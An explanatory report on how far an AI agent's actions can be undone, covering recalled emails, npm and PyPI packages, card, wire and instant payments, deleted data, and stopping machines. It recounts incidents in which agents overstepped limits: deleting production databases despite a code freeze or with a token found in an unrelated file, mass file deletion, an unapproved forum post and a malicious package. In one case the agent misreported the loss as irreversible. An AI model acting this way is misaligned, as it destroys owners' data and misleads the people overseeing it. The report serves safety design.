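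The sender also cannot confirm that a disclosure has done no harm. A recall report can show that the service deleted the message from a mailbox, but not whether the recipient photographed the screen. It is safer to assume that somebody has read the message, even after a successful recall.

The damage depends a lot on the information. If an agent emails out a password, the password's owner can change it within minutes, and the disclosure then matters only if somebody used the old password before the change. A secret launch date stops being sensitive on the day of the launch. A patient's diagnosis may stay sensitive for life and can't be replaced. If an agent discloses it, the clinic can only apologise and try to limit the harm.

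An agent at Meta posted on the company's internal forum without approval. Such a post is among the easiest to recall, because the company can delete it for every reader at once and write to all its employees. Neither step undoes what an employee has already done in response to the post.

If an agent sends a link to a document instead of attaching the file, the owner can later withdraw permission to open it. This keeps out people who have not opened the document yet but does nothing about those who have. Office 365 for IT Pros similarly recommends encrypting confidential email so that only a chosen group can read it.

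### Published software packages

Programmers publish code in packages, which other people's computers download and run, often automatically. The main public collections are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An agent that writes software may have permission to publish to both.

npm limits removal. An author can withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other package on npm depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. An author who misses these conditions can mark the package as deprecated, which shows a warning to anyone who installs it but leaves it available.

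These limits exist because removal can also do damage. In 2016, a developer withdrew a tiny npm package called left-pad, which thousands of other projects used directly or indirectly. Their builds began to fail, and npm had to restore the package. An agent that deletes a package to correct a mistake could similarly break the projects that depend on it, and do more harm than the mistake did.

PyPI lets authors delete a release or "yank" it, which leaves the files in place but makes installation tools skip them unless someone requests that exact version. Yanking suits a release with an ordinary bug because projects that rely on it keep working. It is the wrong choice for a harmful package because projects set to use that exact version will keep installing it.

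Neither collection lets an author replace a bad release under the same version number, so the author has to publish a new version and users have to install it. Removing a package also does not delete the copies that companies often keep for themselves.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured test, and that the package had run on 15 systems. Stopping the model after publication could not have prevented those runs, because the systems downloaded the package from PyPI, not from the model. Removing the package prevents new downloads from PyPI, but the owners of the 15 systems still have to find out what it did and repair each one.

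## Can an executed payment be reversed?

The owner of an AI agent can often get a mistaken payment back, but usually someone on the receiving side has to return the money, because cancelling the payment seldom works. The rules on when the receiving side must return it differ widely between cards, bank transfers and cryptocurrencies.

### What "payment sent" can mean

When an agent's payment tool returns "payment sent", any of these things may have just happened:

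| Moment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The tool asks a bank or payment company to pay |
| Authorisation | The payer's bank checks the account and approves the payment |
| Acceptance | A bank takes on the duty to carry out the order |
| Capture | In a card payment, the merchant claims the approved money |
| Clearing | The banks exchange details and work out who owes what |
| Settlement | The money moves between the banks |

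Not every payment goes through all six. A card payment can take days to go from authorisation to settlement, while an instant transfer takes seconds. A payment is final when the payer's side can no longer undo it without agreement from someone on the receiving side.

### Voids, refunds and chargebacks

Suppose an agent orders a $400 office chair by card.

1. The shop asks the card's issuer, the bank that gave the buyer the card, to authorise $400. The issuer approves and reserves the money, and the buyer sees a pending charge.
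2. The shop captures the $400, often when it ships the chair.
3. The card network clears and settles the payment, usually within a few days.

Before capture, the shop can void the payment by telling the issuer to release the reserved money. No refund is needed because no money has moved. If the shop does nothing, the authorisation expires, often after about a week.

After capture, the shop can only give a refund, which is a new payment in the opposite direction and therefore a form of compensation. The refund usually takes several business days. The payment processor may keep its fee for the original sale, so the shop can lose money even though the buyer gets everything back.

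The buyer's agent cannot void the payment and has to ask the shop to do it. Many online shops authorise and capture in a single request, which leaves little or no time for a void. If the agent works for the shop and charges customers' cards, the shop can leave time for a void by having the agent authorise first and capture an hour later. This two-step pattern also suits other kinds of action.

If the shop refuses a refund, the buyer can ask the card issuer for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop through the card network. The buyer needs a recognised reason, such as fraud, a duplicate charge or goods that never arrived. A buyer whose agent chose the wrong chair does not obviously have such a reason if the shop delivered what the agent ordered. The shop can also contest a chargeback with evidence.

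### How the payment systems compare

The table covers the main payment systems an agent might use. ACH is the US network that processes payroll and bill payments in batches. FedNow is the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, and SEPA Instant is the European scheme for instant transfers in euros.

| System | When a payment becomes final | Who can cancel or reverse it | Time allowed | Must the recipient agree? |
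|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | When the time for disputes runs out | The merchant by void or refund, or the issuer by chargeback | Void until capture, chargeback generally up to about 120 days | Not to a chargeback, but the merchant can contest it |
| ACH | When the sender's bank passes it to the network, except for certain errors | The sender, through its bank | 5 banking days after settlement | No, but the recipient's bank can refuse |
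| US wire | When the bank receiving the order accepts it | The sender before acceptance, and afterwards usually only with the bank's agreement | No fixed period for a request after acceptance | Not always, but getting the money back may depend on the courts |
| FedNow | When the service records the transfer or notifies the recipient's bank, whichever comes first | Nobody, but the sender's bank can request a return | Request within 60 days, or later for fraud | The recipient's bank must agree |
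| SEPA Instant | When the recipient gets the money, within 10 seconds | Nobody, but the sender's bank can request it back | The recipient's bank must answer within 15 banking business days | Generally yes |
| Blockchain | When the network has confirmed it, which takes from seconds to about an hour | The sender, only while it is pending and only on some networks | Until the network includes it in a block | Yes, by sending a new payment |

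Among bank transfers, ACH payments come closest to being reversible. Stockman Bank's customer page, *Reversals*, says the payee must receive notice of a reversal but does not have to authorise it, and lists the permitted reasons as a wrong amount, a wrong account number, a duplicate or a wrong date. However, the recipient's bank has no obligation to process a reversal and may return it if the account has too little money, according to *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) from Nacha, which writes the ACH rules.

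The permitted reasons for a reversal cover clerical errors, where the payment differs from what the sender intended. An agent is more likely to make an error of judgement. If it misreads an email and decides to pay the wrong supplier, the payment still matches what the agent intended, so a reversal probably does not apply. The sender's bank can still request a return for any reason. The recipient's bank must reply within ten banking days but does not have to agree, according to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*.

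The European rules give the recipient more protection. France has a procedure for banks that send a whole batch of ordinary transfers twice or to the wrong accounts. Even then, the recipient has to consent, according to the French committee for banking standards (CFONB, 2025).

### One wrong invoice, three ways to pay

Suppose an agent receives a removal firm's $6,000 invoice meant for another company with a similar name. It pays the invoice at 10:00:00, and its operator stops the agent at 10:00:30.

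If the agent paid by card, the issuer has probably authorised the payment, but the removal firm may not have captured it yet. If it hasn't, it can void the payment, and the full $6,000 stays in the company's account. If the firm has captured it, the company can ask for a refund. If the firm refuses, the company has a fairly good case for a chargeback, because the firm didn't move its furniture.

If the agent paid by wire, the operator should call the bank immediately. US wires fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* sets out New York's cancellation rule, section 4-A-211. A cancellation works if the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act on it before accepting the payment order. A request made thirty seconds after the payment may be soon enough if the bank is still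 checking the order. The request must also pass the bank's security check unless the bank waives it, so the company needs someone who can prove to the bank that they are authorized to cancel.

Once the company's bank has accepted the order and passed it on, the company can cancel only if that bank agrees or a rule of the wire system allows it, and the order sent to the next bank must also be cancelled. After the removal firm's bank has accepted the payment, the law allows cancellation only if the payment was unauthorised or resulted from certain mistakes. One such mistake is paying someone who was not entitled to the money, which fits this invoice. The removal firm's bank may then recover the money from the firm as far as the law on mistaken payments allows. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the company must cover any losses and legal fees that a bank incurs after agreeing to cancel,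 even if the attempt fails.

If the agent paid by instant transfer, the removal firm has probably had the money for at least 20 seconds. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), the firm's bank should make the money available within a few seconds. The company's bank can request a return, and the firm's bank should answer by midnight Eastern Time on the next business day, or within ten business days if it needs to investigate. The firm's bank can return all, part or none of the money.

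In Europe, the company's bank would send a similar request. The European Payments Council's *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT Inst R-transactions* (2024) lists the answers the recipient's bank can give, including that the recipient claims to be entitled to the money and that the account no longer holds enough. In both cases, the sender should contact the recipient directly, according to the guidance. The company might also have a legal claim, but going to court is slow and expensive for $6,000.

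An honest removal firm would probably return the full $6,000 however the agent had paid. The payment method matters much more if the invoice came from a criminal, who would move the money on at once. A chargeback could still succeed because the card network can collect from the merchant's bank. After a wire or instant transfer, the company would have to recover the money from an account that may already be empty.

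### How agent payment schemes limit the damage

Payment companies have started building systems for purchases by agents. These systems mostly restrict payments before an agent makes them, and leave refunds and disputes to the underlying card or transfer system.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Under AP2, the user signs a mandate, a digital document that shows what the agent may buy. If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise, they sign an "open" mandate with conditions, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a purchase that meets those conditions.

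AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes limits on the amount, payee, date and number of payments, and a total budget for repeated payments. In its sample purchase, a user allows an agent to spend up to $200 on gold sneakers from one shop. This permission, called a mandate, is valid for an hour, but the agent signs a $199 payment 13 seconds after it begins. If the user changes their mind after a minute, the 59 minutes left on the mandate don't help, because the agent has already signed the payment.

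Spending limits are useful because they work even when nobody is watching the agent. An agent with a total budget of $1,000 cannot spend more than that under its mandate, however long it runs. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code, not a language model, to check the limits. But if the user described the shoes they wanted too loosely, the purchase of a wrong pair for $199 can still pass every check.

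AP2's main specification does not describe how a user withdraws an open mandate early. It recommends setting the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. A user who wants time to reconsider could also set an earliest payment date, such as tomorrow, but that would only help if the user could withdraw the payment before then.

Mandates can also serve as evidence in a dispute, although AP2 leaves the dispute process to others. In *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, Massar accepts that this evidence works within a single transaction, but objects that returns and chargebacks often come weeks or months later, when the agent and session that created the mandate are gone.

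The evidence may also help the merchant more than the buyer. PayPal expects AP2 mandates to give merchants stronger protection in disputes. This is fair when a buyer falsely denies approving a purchase. But if an agent makes a bad choice within its limits, the user's signature makes it harder to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

The card networks have similar programmes. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, give an agent a token that stands in for the card number. The token can limit what the agent spends, and the issuer can block it without replacing the card. The purchases are still card payments, so the buyer can still ask for a chargeback.

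x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, offers much less protection after a payment. An agent requests a web page or service, the server replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value. In the common version for Ethereum-type networks, the signed payment expires after a set time, and the token's software may let the payer cancel it before anyone submits it. After the network confirms the payment, only the seller can return the money. This is reasonable for a web page that costs a cent, but not for a $6,000 invoice.

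AP2's first version focused on cards and other methods where the merchant collects the money. Its developers plan to add real-time bank transfers and digital currencies. These payments are much harder to reverse, so the limits in the mandate will matter more.

### Revoking permission does not cancel a payment

Blocking the agent's card token or deleting its mandate after a bad payment revokes the agent's authority to make new payments, but does not bring back money it has already spent. A shop that obtained an authorisation beforehand can often still capture the funds.

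Stopping an agent does not necessarily cancel the recurring payments it has set up. Suppose an agent signs its owner up for a $30 monthly subscription, and the owner shuts the agent down the next day. The subscription company still has the card details and will keep charging $30 every month, or $360 a year, until the owner cancels the subscription or blocks the company from charging the card.

Who bears a loss can also depend on when the owner revokes permission. Under Regulation E, the US rules for consumers' electronic transfers, a consumer who gives another person access to an account is generally responsible for that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. The rule was written with people in mind, and how it applies to software agents is not settled. It still gives the owner a good reason to tell the bank immediately, as well as switching off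 the agent.

### What finality protects, and what it costs

Irreversible payments benefit the people who receive them. A shop can hand over a laptop after an instant transfer knowing that the buyer cannot reverse the payment. A dishonest buyer who pays by card can keep the laptop and claim that it never arrived, and the shop may lose both the laptop and the money. A worker who receives wages on Friday also needs to be able to pay rent with them on Saturday.

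The drawback is that nobody has time to catch a mistake. The ECB's *Status update on SCT Inst scheme* describes ten seconds as a hard limit for instant euro transfers. The user in the earlier email example, who took 25 seconds to react, would have been too late. Payment Expert (2026) notes that the scheme has removed its own cap on transfer size, so a single mistake can be very large unless the bank or customer sets a limit.

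Before an instant transfer, banks in the EU must check whether the payee's name matches the account number, according to OeNB's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*. The check catches a mistyped account number and some fake invoices. It would not catch the removal firm's invoice, because the name and account number on it are both correct.

Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022), a bank that receives a FedNow payment can delay crediting its customer if it has reasonable cause to believe that the customer is not entitled or permitted to have the money. It should normally investigate and decide by midnight on the next business day. If it rejects the payment, it must send the money back.

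The UK allows the sending bank a longer delay. Since October 2024, a bank can hold a payment for up to 72 hours past the usual deadline, the end of the next business day, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It can do this only if it needs the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay, unless that would be unlawful, and it must cover any interest or charges the delay causes.

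This rule is a sensible compromise because most payments still arrive in seconds, and only suspicious ones wait. If a criminal tricks an agent with a fake invoice, the bank may catch the payment days after somebody has stopped the agent. But the rule does not cover an agent's honest mistake, and the bank has to become suspicious before the money leaves. The account's owner should make sure the bank's questions go to a person, because an agent that manages the inbox might confirm the payment it was tricked into making.

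## When is deleted data gone for good?

A deletion is often easier to reverse than an email or a payment because the data's owner can recover it without a recipient's help. Recovery depends on whether another copy exists and who can access it.

### What a delete command removes

Many delete commands hide the data first and destroy it later, if at all. The table shows where a copy can survive.

| Layer | What deleting does | When the data is gone |
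|---|---|---|
| Trash folder | Moves the item out of sight | When somebody empties the trash or the time limit passes |
| Soft delete | Marks the data as deleted and schedules its removal | When the scheduled time comes |
| Object versions | Hides the current version of a file and keeps the older ones | When somebody, or a clean-up rule, deletes the versions themselves |
| Snapshot | Leaves an earlier record of the disk in place, unless it disappears with the disk | When the system removes the snapshot |
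| Separate backup | Leaves a copy on another system untouched | When the copy expires or somebody with access deletes it |
| Encryption key | Leaves the data in place but makes it unreadable | When the last copy of the key is gone |

Trash folders in other services work much like Gmail's bin. Roboflow, which makes tools for training image-recognition models, also keeps a deleted project for 30 days, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. A user can therefore recover a project that an agent deleted by mistake, but not if the agent then emptied the trash to tidy up. Deleting a project also cancels any training under way, and restoring the project would presumably not restart the training.

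A soft delete delays the point at which data can no longer be recovered. If a service destroys a database 48 hours after the delete command, the owner has 48 hours to restore it. Stopping the agent does not cancel the deletion, so somebody has to notice it and cancel it within that time, which may not happen if nobody is working over a weekend.

A snapshot records what a disk held at one moment. It is quick to make because it usually shares unchanged data with the disk instead of copying it, but that also means it may be lost if the disk is. A separate backup takes longer to make but is safer, especially if the agent's account cannot delete it. Either one restores the data only as it was when the snapshot or backup was made, so restoring from a nightly backup can lose up to a day's work.

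Backups also expire. Suppose a company keeps backups for 30 days, and an agent damages a file that nobody opens for six weeks. By then, every remaining backup contains the damaged file.

Destroying an encryption key can make every copy of the data unreadable at once, including the backups, if the same key protects them all. Companies do this deliberately when they need to erase data they have copied to many places. An agent with permission to delete keys could do it by accident. Amazon's key service reduces this risk by waiting at least seven days before deleting a key.

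### How one delete call can be recoverable or final

Railway is a cloud company that runs other companies' software and stores their databases on volumes, which are virtual disks. A person can delete a volume in Railway's web dashboard, and a program can delete one by sending the "volumeDelete" command to Railway's API. A customer's ability to undo the deletion has depended on when it happened and whether it was made through the dashboard or the API.

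| Date of the deletion | Through the dashboard | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | Final | Final |
| August 2025 to late April 2026 | Restorable for 48 hours | Final |
| Since late April 2026 | Restorable for 48 hours | Restorable for 48 hours |

Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) announced the first change, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the second.

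Between those dates, one customer deleted the wrong volume. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reports that two volumes were in conflict on 13 April 2026, and the customer used the API to delete the one that held the company's production data, the data its live service runs on. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Three weeks later, the customer would have had two days to undo it.

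According to Railway's reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), nobody can shorten the new 48-hour deletion delay, which is useful because an agent cannot skip it either. But the API's response does not mention the delay. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting a volume, seeing it still listed and running the command repeatedly. An agent that receives the same response cannot tell its user whether the deletion is still reversible.

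Deleting a cloud database run by the database company ScyllaDB used to delete its nightly backups too. ScyllaDB now keeps the backups for one day by default, and whoever sends the delete command can set any period from 0 to 60 days. If an agent sets it to 0, ScyllaDB deletes the backups immediately.

A soft delete also protects only against deletions at its own layer. After Railway's change, an SQL command deleted all the tables in another customer's database, as docrocket-mad reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The volume was intact, so Railway had no deleted volume to restore. According to the reply that settled the thread, Railway cannot reverse individual database commands unless the customer has made backups. The customer had copied the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to rebuild the data from the database's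 log of recent changes.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, but the freeze was only an instruction to the model, like Yue's condition to OpenClaw.

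By the agent's own account, the deletion took seconds. Lemkin found out afterwards, so he had no chance to stop it.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit could not roll back a database and that it had destroyed every version. Analytics India Magazine reported that the deletion was irreversible. But Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025) describes this as a manual recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and a one-click restore for a whole project, as The Stack reported.

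Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on new code would not touch live data. It also improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation probably matters most, because it does not depend on the model following an instruction.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Crane, described losing the production database in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which held the production data. To delete the volume, it sent "volumeDelete"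 using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

Crane's post and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page date this to Friday 24 April 2026, though some press reports give 25 April.

A single request caused the whole deletion, which took nine seconds. Stopping the agent could have helped only before it sent that request, while it was searching unrelated files for a token, and only if somebody was watching.

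Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete volumes. He wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. He also explains that the API deleted volumes immediately because customers' automated scripts relied on commands taking effect at once.

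Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them on the same volume, that they disappeared with it, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab said the command only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. Both men had a stake in the dispute, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab works for Railway. But Railway did recover the database, and Crane confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab said the recovery included all the data. At least one recent copy had therefore survived.

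Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway could reverse the deletion but Crane could not, because only Railway could reach the surviving copy. The customer who made the same API call on 13 April may also have had recoverable data, if Railway kept an offsite copy of it. The employee who called that deletion permanent did not mention offsite copies.

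Recovering the database did not undo the disruption on the Saturday before it was recovered, when people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent that day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS was by then running on the three-month-old backup, so somebody presumably had to merge the recovered database with everything the firms had entered since.

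Railway added the 48-hour delay to its API and now delays the deletion of backups as well. With the delay, Crane could have restored the volume himself within minutes. Railway also planned to make each token's access level clearer.

After the deletions, Lemkin's agent and Crane's both described what they had done as irreversible, and both were wrong. Anyone whose agent reports that data is gone should ask the provider whether it can be recovered.

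### The Swedish television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the season after the production company, Mastiff, gave the agent access to its server. One source put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*.

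TV4 disputes the agent's role. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4 first blamed a technical fault, and later said its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Both versions could be partly true, since giving an agent too much access is also a human error, but nobody has published a log that would settle it. Nobody has said how long the deletion took either, so we can't judge whether a stop could have arrived in time.

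There is less dispute about the backups. TV4's programme director said Mastiff's backup system had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors can cut the season again, but nobody has reported recovering any of the lost edit. There are also no reports of changes to Mastiff's systems. A working backup would probably have let the season premiere in November, whoever deleted the edit.

### A deletion slow enough to interrupt

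A developer reported on Reddit in September 2026 that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files (TechRadar, *'I broke something'*). He had asked it to work only on copies, but the test folder contained 614 links to his real files. The agent's clean-up followed the links and deleted what they pointed to.

An AI agent deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*. If it deleted them at a steady rate, stopping it after 25 seconds would have saved about 36,500 files. To stop it that early, the developer would have had to be watching and to realise that the agent was deleting the real files.

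His project used Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files, but those versions were stored on the same computer and the clean-up destroyed them too. A copy on a remote service such as GitHub would have survived. Claude Code has a rewind feature, but it does not cover files deleted by shell commands, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's summary of the documentation. The whole account comes from one Reddit post that has since disappeared.

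### When restoring data destroys later work

Restoring even a complete backup can do damage if somebody has worked on the data since the backup was made. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?*, which mainly proposes a five-level scale for how reversible an agent's action is.

In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, and in some tests a colleague then edited it. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved file, the agent's version and the current version to find and remove only the agent's changes.

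| What the colleague did | Put back the whole file | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Edited a separate paragraph | Colleague's edit erased | File left for a person to fix | Agent's edit removed, colleague's edit kept |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's edit erased | File left for a person to fix | File left for a person to fix |

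The results were the same for all four test files. In another test, the system could not save a copy beforehand, and it withheld the agent's edit.

The four files differed only in their characters and line endings, so they hardly count as four independent tests. It is also unsurprising that an old file lacks newer edits. The result does usefully show that comparing a restored file with its original is a bad test of recovery, because the two match perfectly even though the colleague's newer edits are gone.

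A Git commit saves a set of changes to a project's history, and a soft reset can undo the latest commit without changing the files. This worked for an ordinary commit. When the agent committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the reset restored the files but not Git's markers for the unfinished merge. A programmer who then committed again could record the combined work as an ordinary change, and Git's history would not show that the two lines had been joined.

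The reset did more damage when a colleague had committed after the agent. Moving the history back one step removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. A simple check prevented this by blocking the reset unless the latest commit was still the agent's.

In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a table that an agent had created usually restored the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite kept an empty internal table that had not been there before. This leftover table is harmless for most purposes.

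In another test, someone added a row to the agent's table before the researchers dropped the table, and the row was lost with it. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check against that state would have reported a perfect recovery.

Changing existing data was harder to undo. SQLite had already committed the agent's change by the time the tool returned its result, so the database's rollback command could no longer cancel it. The researchers could reverse the change if they had saved the old value. They set the reversal to run only if nobody had changed the same row since, so that it would not overwrite a newer value.

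An agent that fills in web forms can also lose text by closing a tab. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box. In Safari it did not, but Safari was tested by a different method, so the browser itself may not be the cause. Drafts in a rich text editor, which allows formatting, were not restored in any of the three browsers. If the page saved the draft in the browser after every change, reopening the tab restored it in all three.

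When the researchers restarted Chromium or Firefox with an isolated profile, the profile did not keep the data that the page had saved. Many agents browse with such temporary profiles. Stopping an agent by killing its browser could therefore destroy a long draft, even if the page had already saved it.

These are small tests on invented data, and none involved two people writing at the same time. They show some ways an undo can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

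### What it takes to claim that data is restorable

Waghmare and Sufi argue that having an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone. Somebody must have saved the earlier state, and whoever is responsible must have the authority to restore it and a recovery method they have tested that protects later work.

Each condition can fail separately. The Reddit developer had no surviving copy of his files. Crane lacked the authority to restore his database, because only Railway could reach the copy. Mastiff apparently had a backup system, but it failed when the company needed it. At PocketOS, the later work was whatever the rental firms had entered before the database was restored.

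A company can test whether it can restore deleted data before it gives an agent permission to delete anything. It can copy its database, delete a table from the copy, add a few records to other tables, and then ask whoever is on weekend duty to restore the deleted table without losing the new records. If that takes six hours, the service could be down for six hours after a real deletion. If the person on duty needs help from a colleague who is on holiday, the company should fix that before it gives the agent permission.

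## What happens to a machine already in motion?

A robot arm keeps moving for a short time after somebody stops it, and no backup can undo an injury it causes in that time. If a language model chose the movement, stopping the model may not slow the arm, because separate software usually drives the motors.

### Why stopping takes time and distance

Stopping a machine takes four steps, and the machine is still moving during all of them.

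1. A sensor or a person notices the danger.
2. A signal travels to the controller, the computer that directs the machine's motors.
3. The controller reacts and starts the brakes.
4. The brakes work against the machine's momentum until it stands still.

Suppose a factory cart travels at 1,000 mm per second, a slow walking pace. Its sensor and controller take 0.2 seconds to react, and its brakes then take 0.5 seconds to stop it. The cart covers 200 mm before it starts to brake and another 250 mm while braking, for a total of 450 mm. If the stop command comes over a network that adds a second of delay, the cart covers 1,450 mm.

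At twice the speed, the same brakes take twice as long to stop the cart, and the braking distance is four times as great. The cart would then need 1,400 mm to stop, even without the network delay. An operator who limits how fast an agent can drive a machine therefore reduces the distance it needs to stop.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. According to Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, they differ in what happens to the power supplied to the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine). The machines in the table are examples.

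| Category | How the machine stops | A machine it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop cuts the power at once | A slow conveyor belt, which friction halts almost immediately |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, and the power goes off once it has stopped | A fast robot arm, which could swing on if it lost power in mid-movement |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine, and the power stays on | A packing machine that pauses between boxes and has to hold its position |

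An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or 1 and override every other function, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. The choice between the two depends on a risk assessment of the machine. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 in an emergency. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, so a controller error could restart it.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motor, so the motor cannot brake. Unless the machine has separate mechanical brakes, a heavy part can coast for a long time. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people not to enter the machine's working area while it coasts. A category 1 stop may halt the same machine sooner, but it depends on a working controller, and somebody may have pressed the button because the controller was faulty.

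Cancelling an agent's run does none of these things. It affects the program that chose the movement and leaves the motors as they were.

### How far away a person must be

Factories often protect people with a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when somebody breaks one. The curtain must stand far enough from the machine that the machine has stopped before the person can reach it. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such safeguards, long gave the distance as:

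*S = K × T + C*

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition, replaced the 2010 edition and changed the notation. The formula is now as follows, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

*S = (K × T) + DDS + Z*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The separation distance between the safeguard and the danger zone, which must be at least 100 mm |
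| K | The speed of the approaching person, either 1,600 mm per second for walking or 2,000 for a reaching arm |
| T | The time from the moment the safeguard detects the person until the machine no longer poses the danger |
| DDS | How far a hand or another part of the body can get past the safeguard before triggering it |
| Z | An allowance for problems such as measurement errors and weakening brakes |

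DDS takes the place of the old C, as Controls, Drives & Automation explains. Z is a separate supplement.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm behind a light curtain. The curtain and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, the arm takes 0.35 seconds to stop, and the designer adds a margin of 0.05 seconds, so T is 0.5 seconds. DDS is 100 mm and Z is 50 mm. At the reaching speed of 2,000 mm per second, S would be 1,150 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the standard allows the designer to use the walking speed of 1,600 mm per second instead, as long as the result is at least 500 mm. S is then 1,600 × 0.5 + 100 + 50 = 950 mm.

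If the stop signal crosses a network that adds one second, T becomes 1.5 seconds and the distance grows to 2,550 mm. That is 1.6 metres more on every side from which a person can approach, and many workshops do not have that much room.

The designer has to plan for the network's longest delay, not its average, just as engineers measuring T take the highest of ten measurements. If a stop signal usually arrives within 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes a second, the curtain has to be far enough from the machine to allow for the full second. If the connection can fail completely, no distance is enough, so the part of the system that protects people should not depend on that connection.

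*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) applies this principle to robots that work beside people. During design, a language model helps engineers turn a safety standard into speeds, delays and braking distances. Once the robot is running, a local computer uses a fixed rule, without the model, to compare the person's distance from the robot with the required distance.

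A machine that moves towards the person needs more room. The 2024 edition adds a term for the distance the machine travels before it stops. For the factory cart, with the same allowances as for the arm, the separation distance is 1,600 × 0.7 + 450 + 150 = 1,720 mm. An extra second of delay raises it to 4,320 mm, because the person and the cart both keep moving during that second.

These distances are based on people walking or reaching, not running, jumping or falling, and the standard applies only to people aged 14 and over. It also doesn't cover fumes, ejected material or falling objects, so a person at the correct distance from a robot arm could still be hurt by a part that flies out of its gripper.

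### When cutting the power does the damage

Some machines need power to stay safe. For these, the quickest stop can itself cause the irreversible harm. The table gives three examples.

| Machine | If the power goes at once | A safer way to end |
|---|---|---|
| A crane holding a steel plate with an electromagnet | The plate falls | Lower the plate to the ground, then switch off the magnet |
| A drone hovering at 20 metres | It falls for about 2 seconds and hits the ground at roughly 70 km/h, ignoring air resistance | Land, then switch off the rotors |
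| A chemical reactor whose contents give off heat | The reaction continues without cooling or stirring, and the reactor may overheat | Stop adding chemicals, and keep cooling and stirring until the reaction has ended |

In each case, the operator wants to bring the machine to a safe state, a phrase that the EU's AI Act also uses. For these machines, it means a condition they can stay in without hurting anyone or destroying anything. Being motionless is sometimes enough, but a reactor without cooling is dangerous even when nothing in it is moving.

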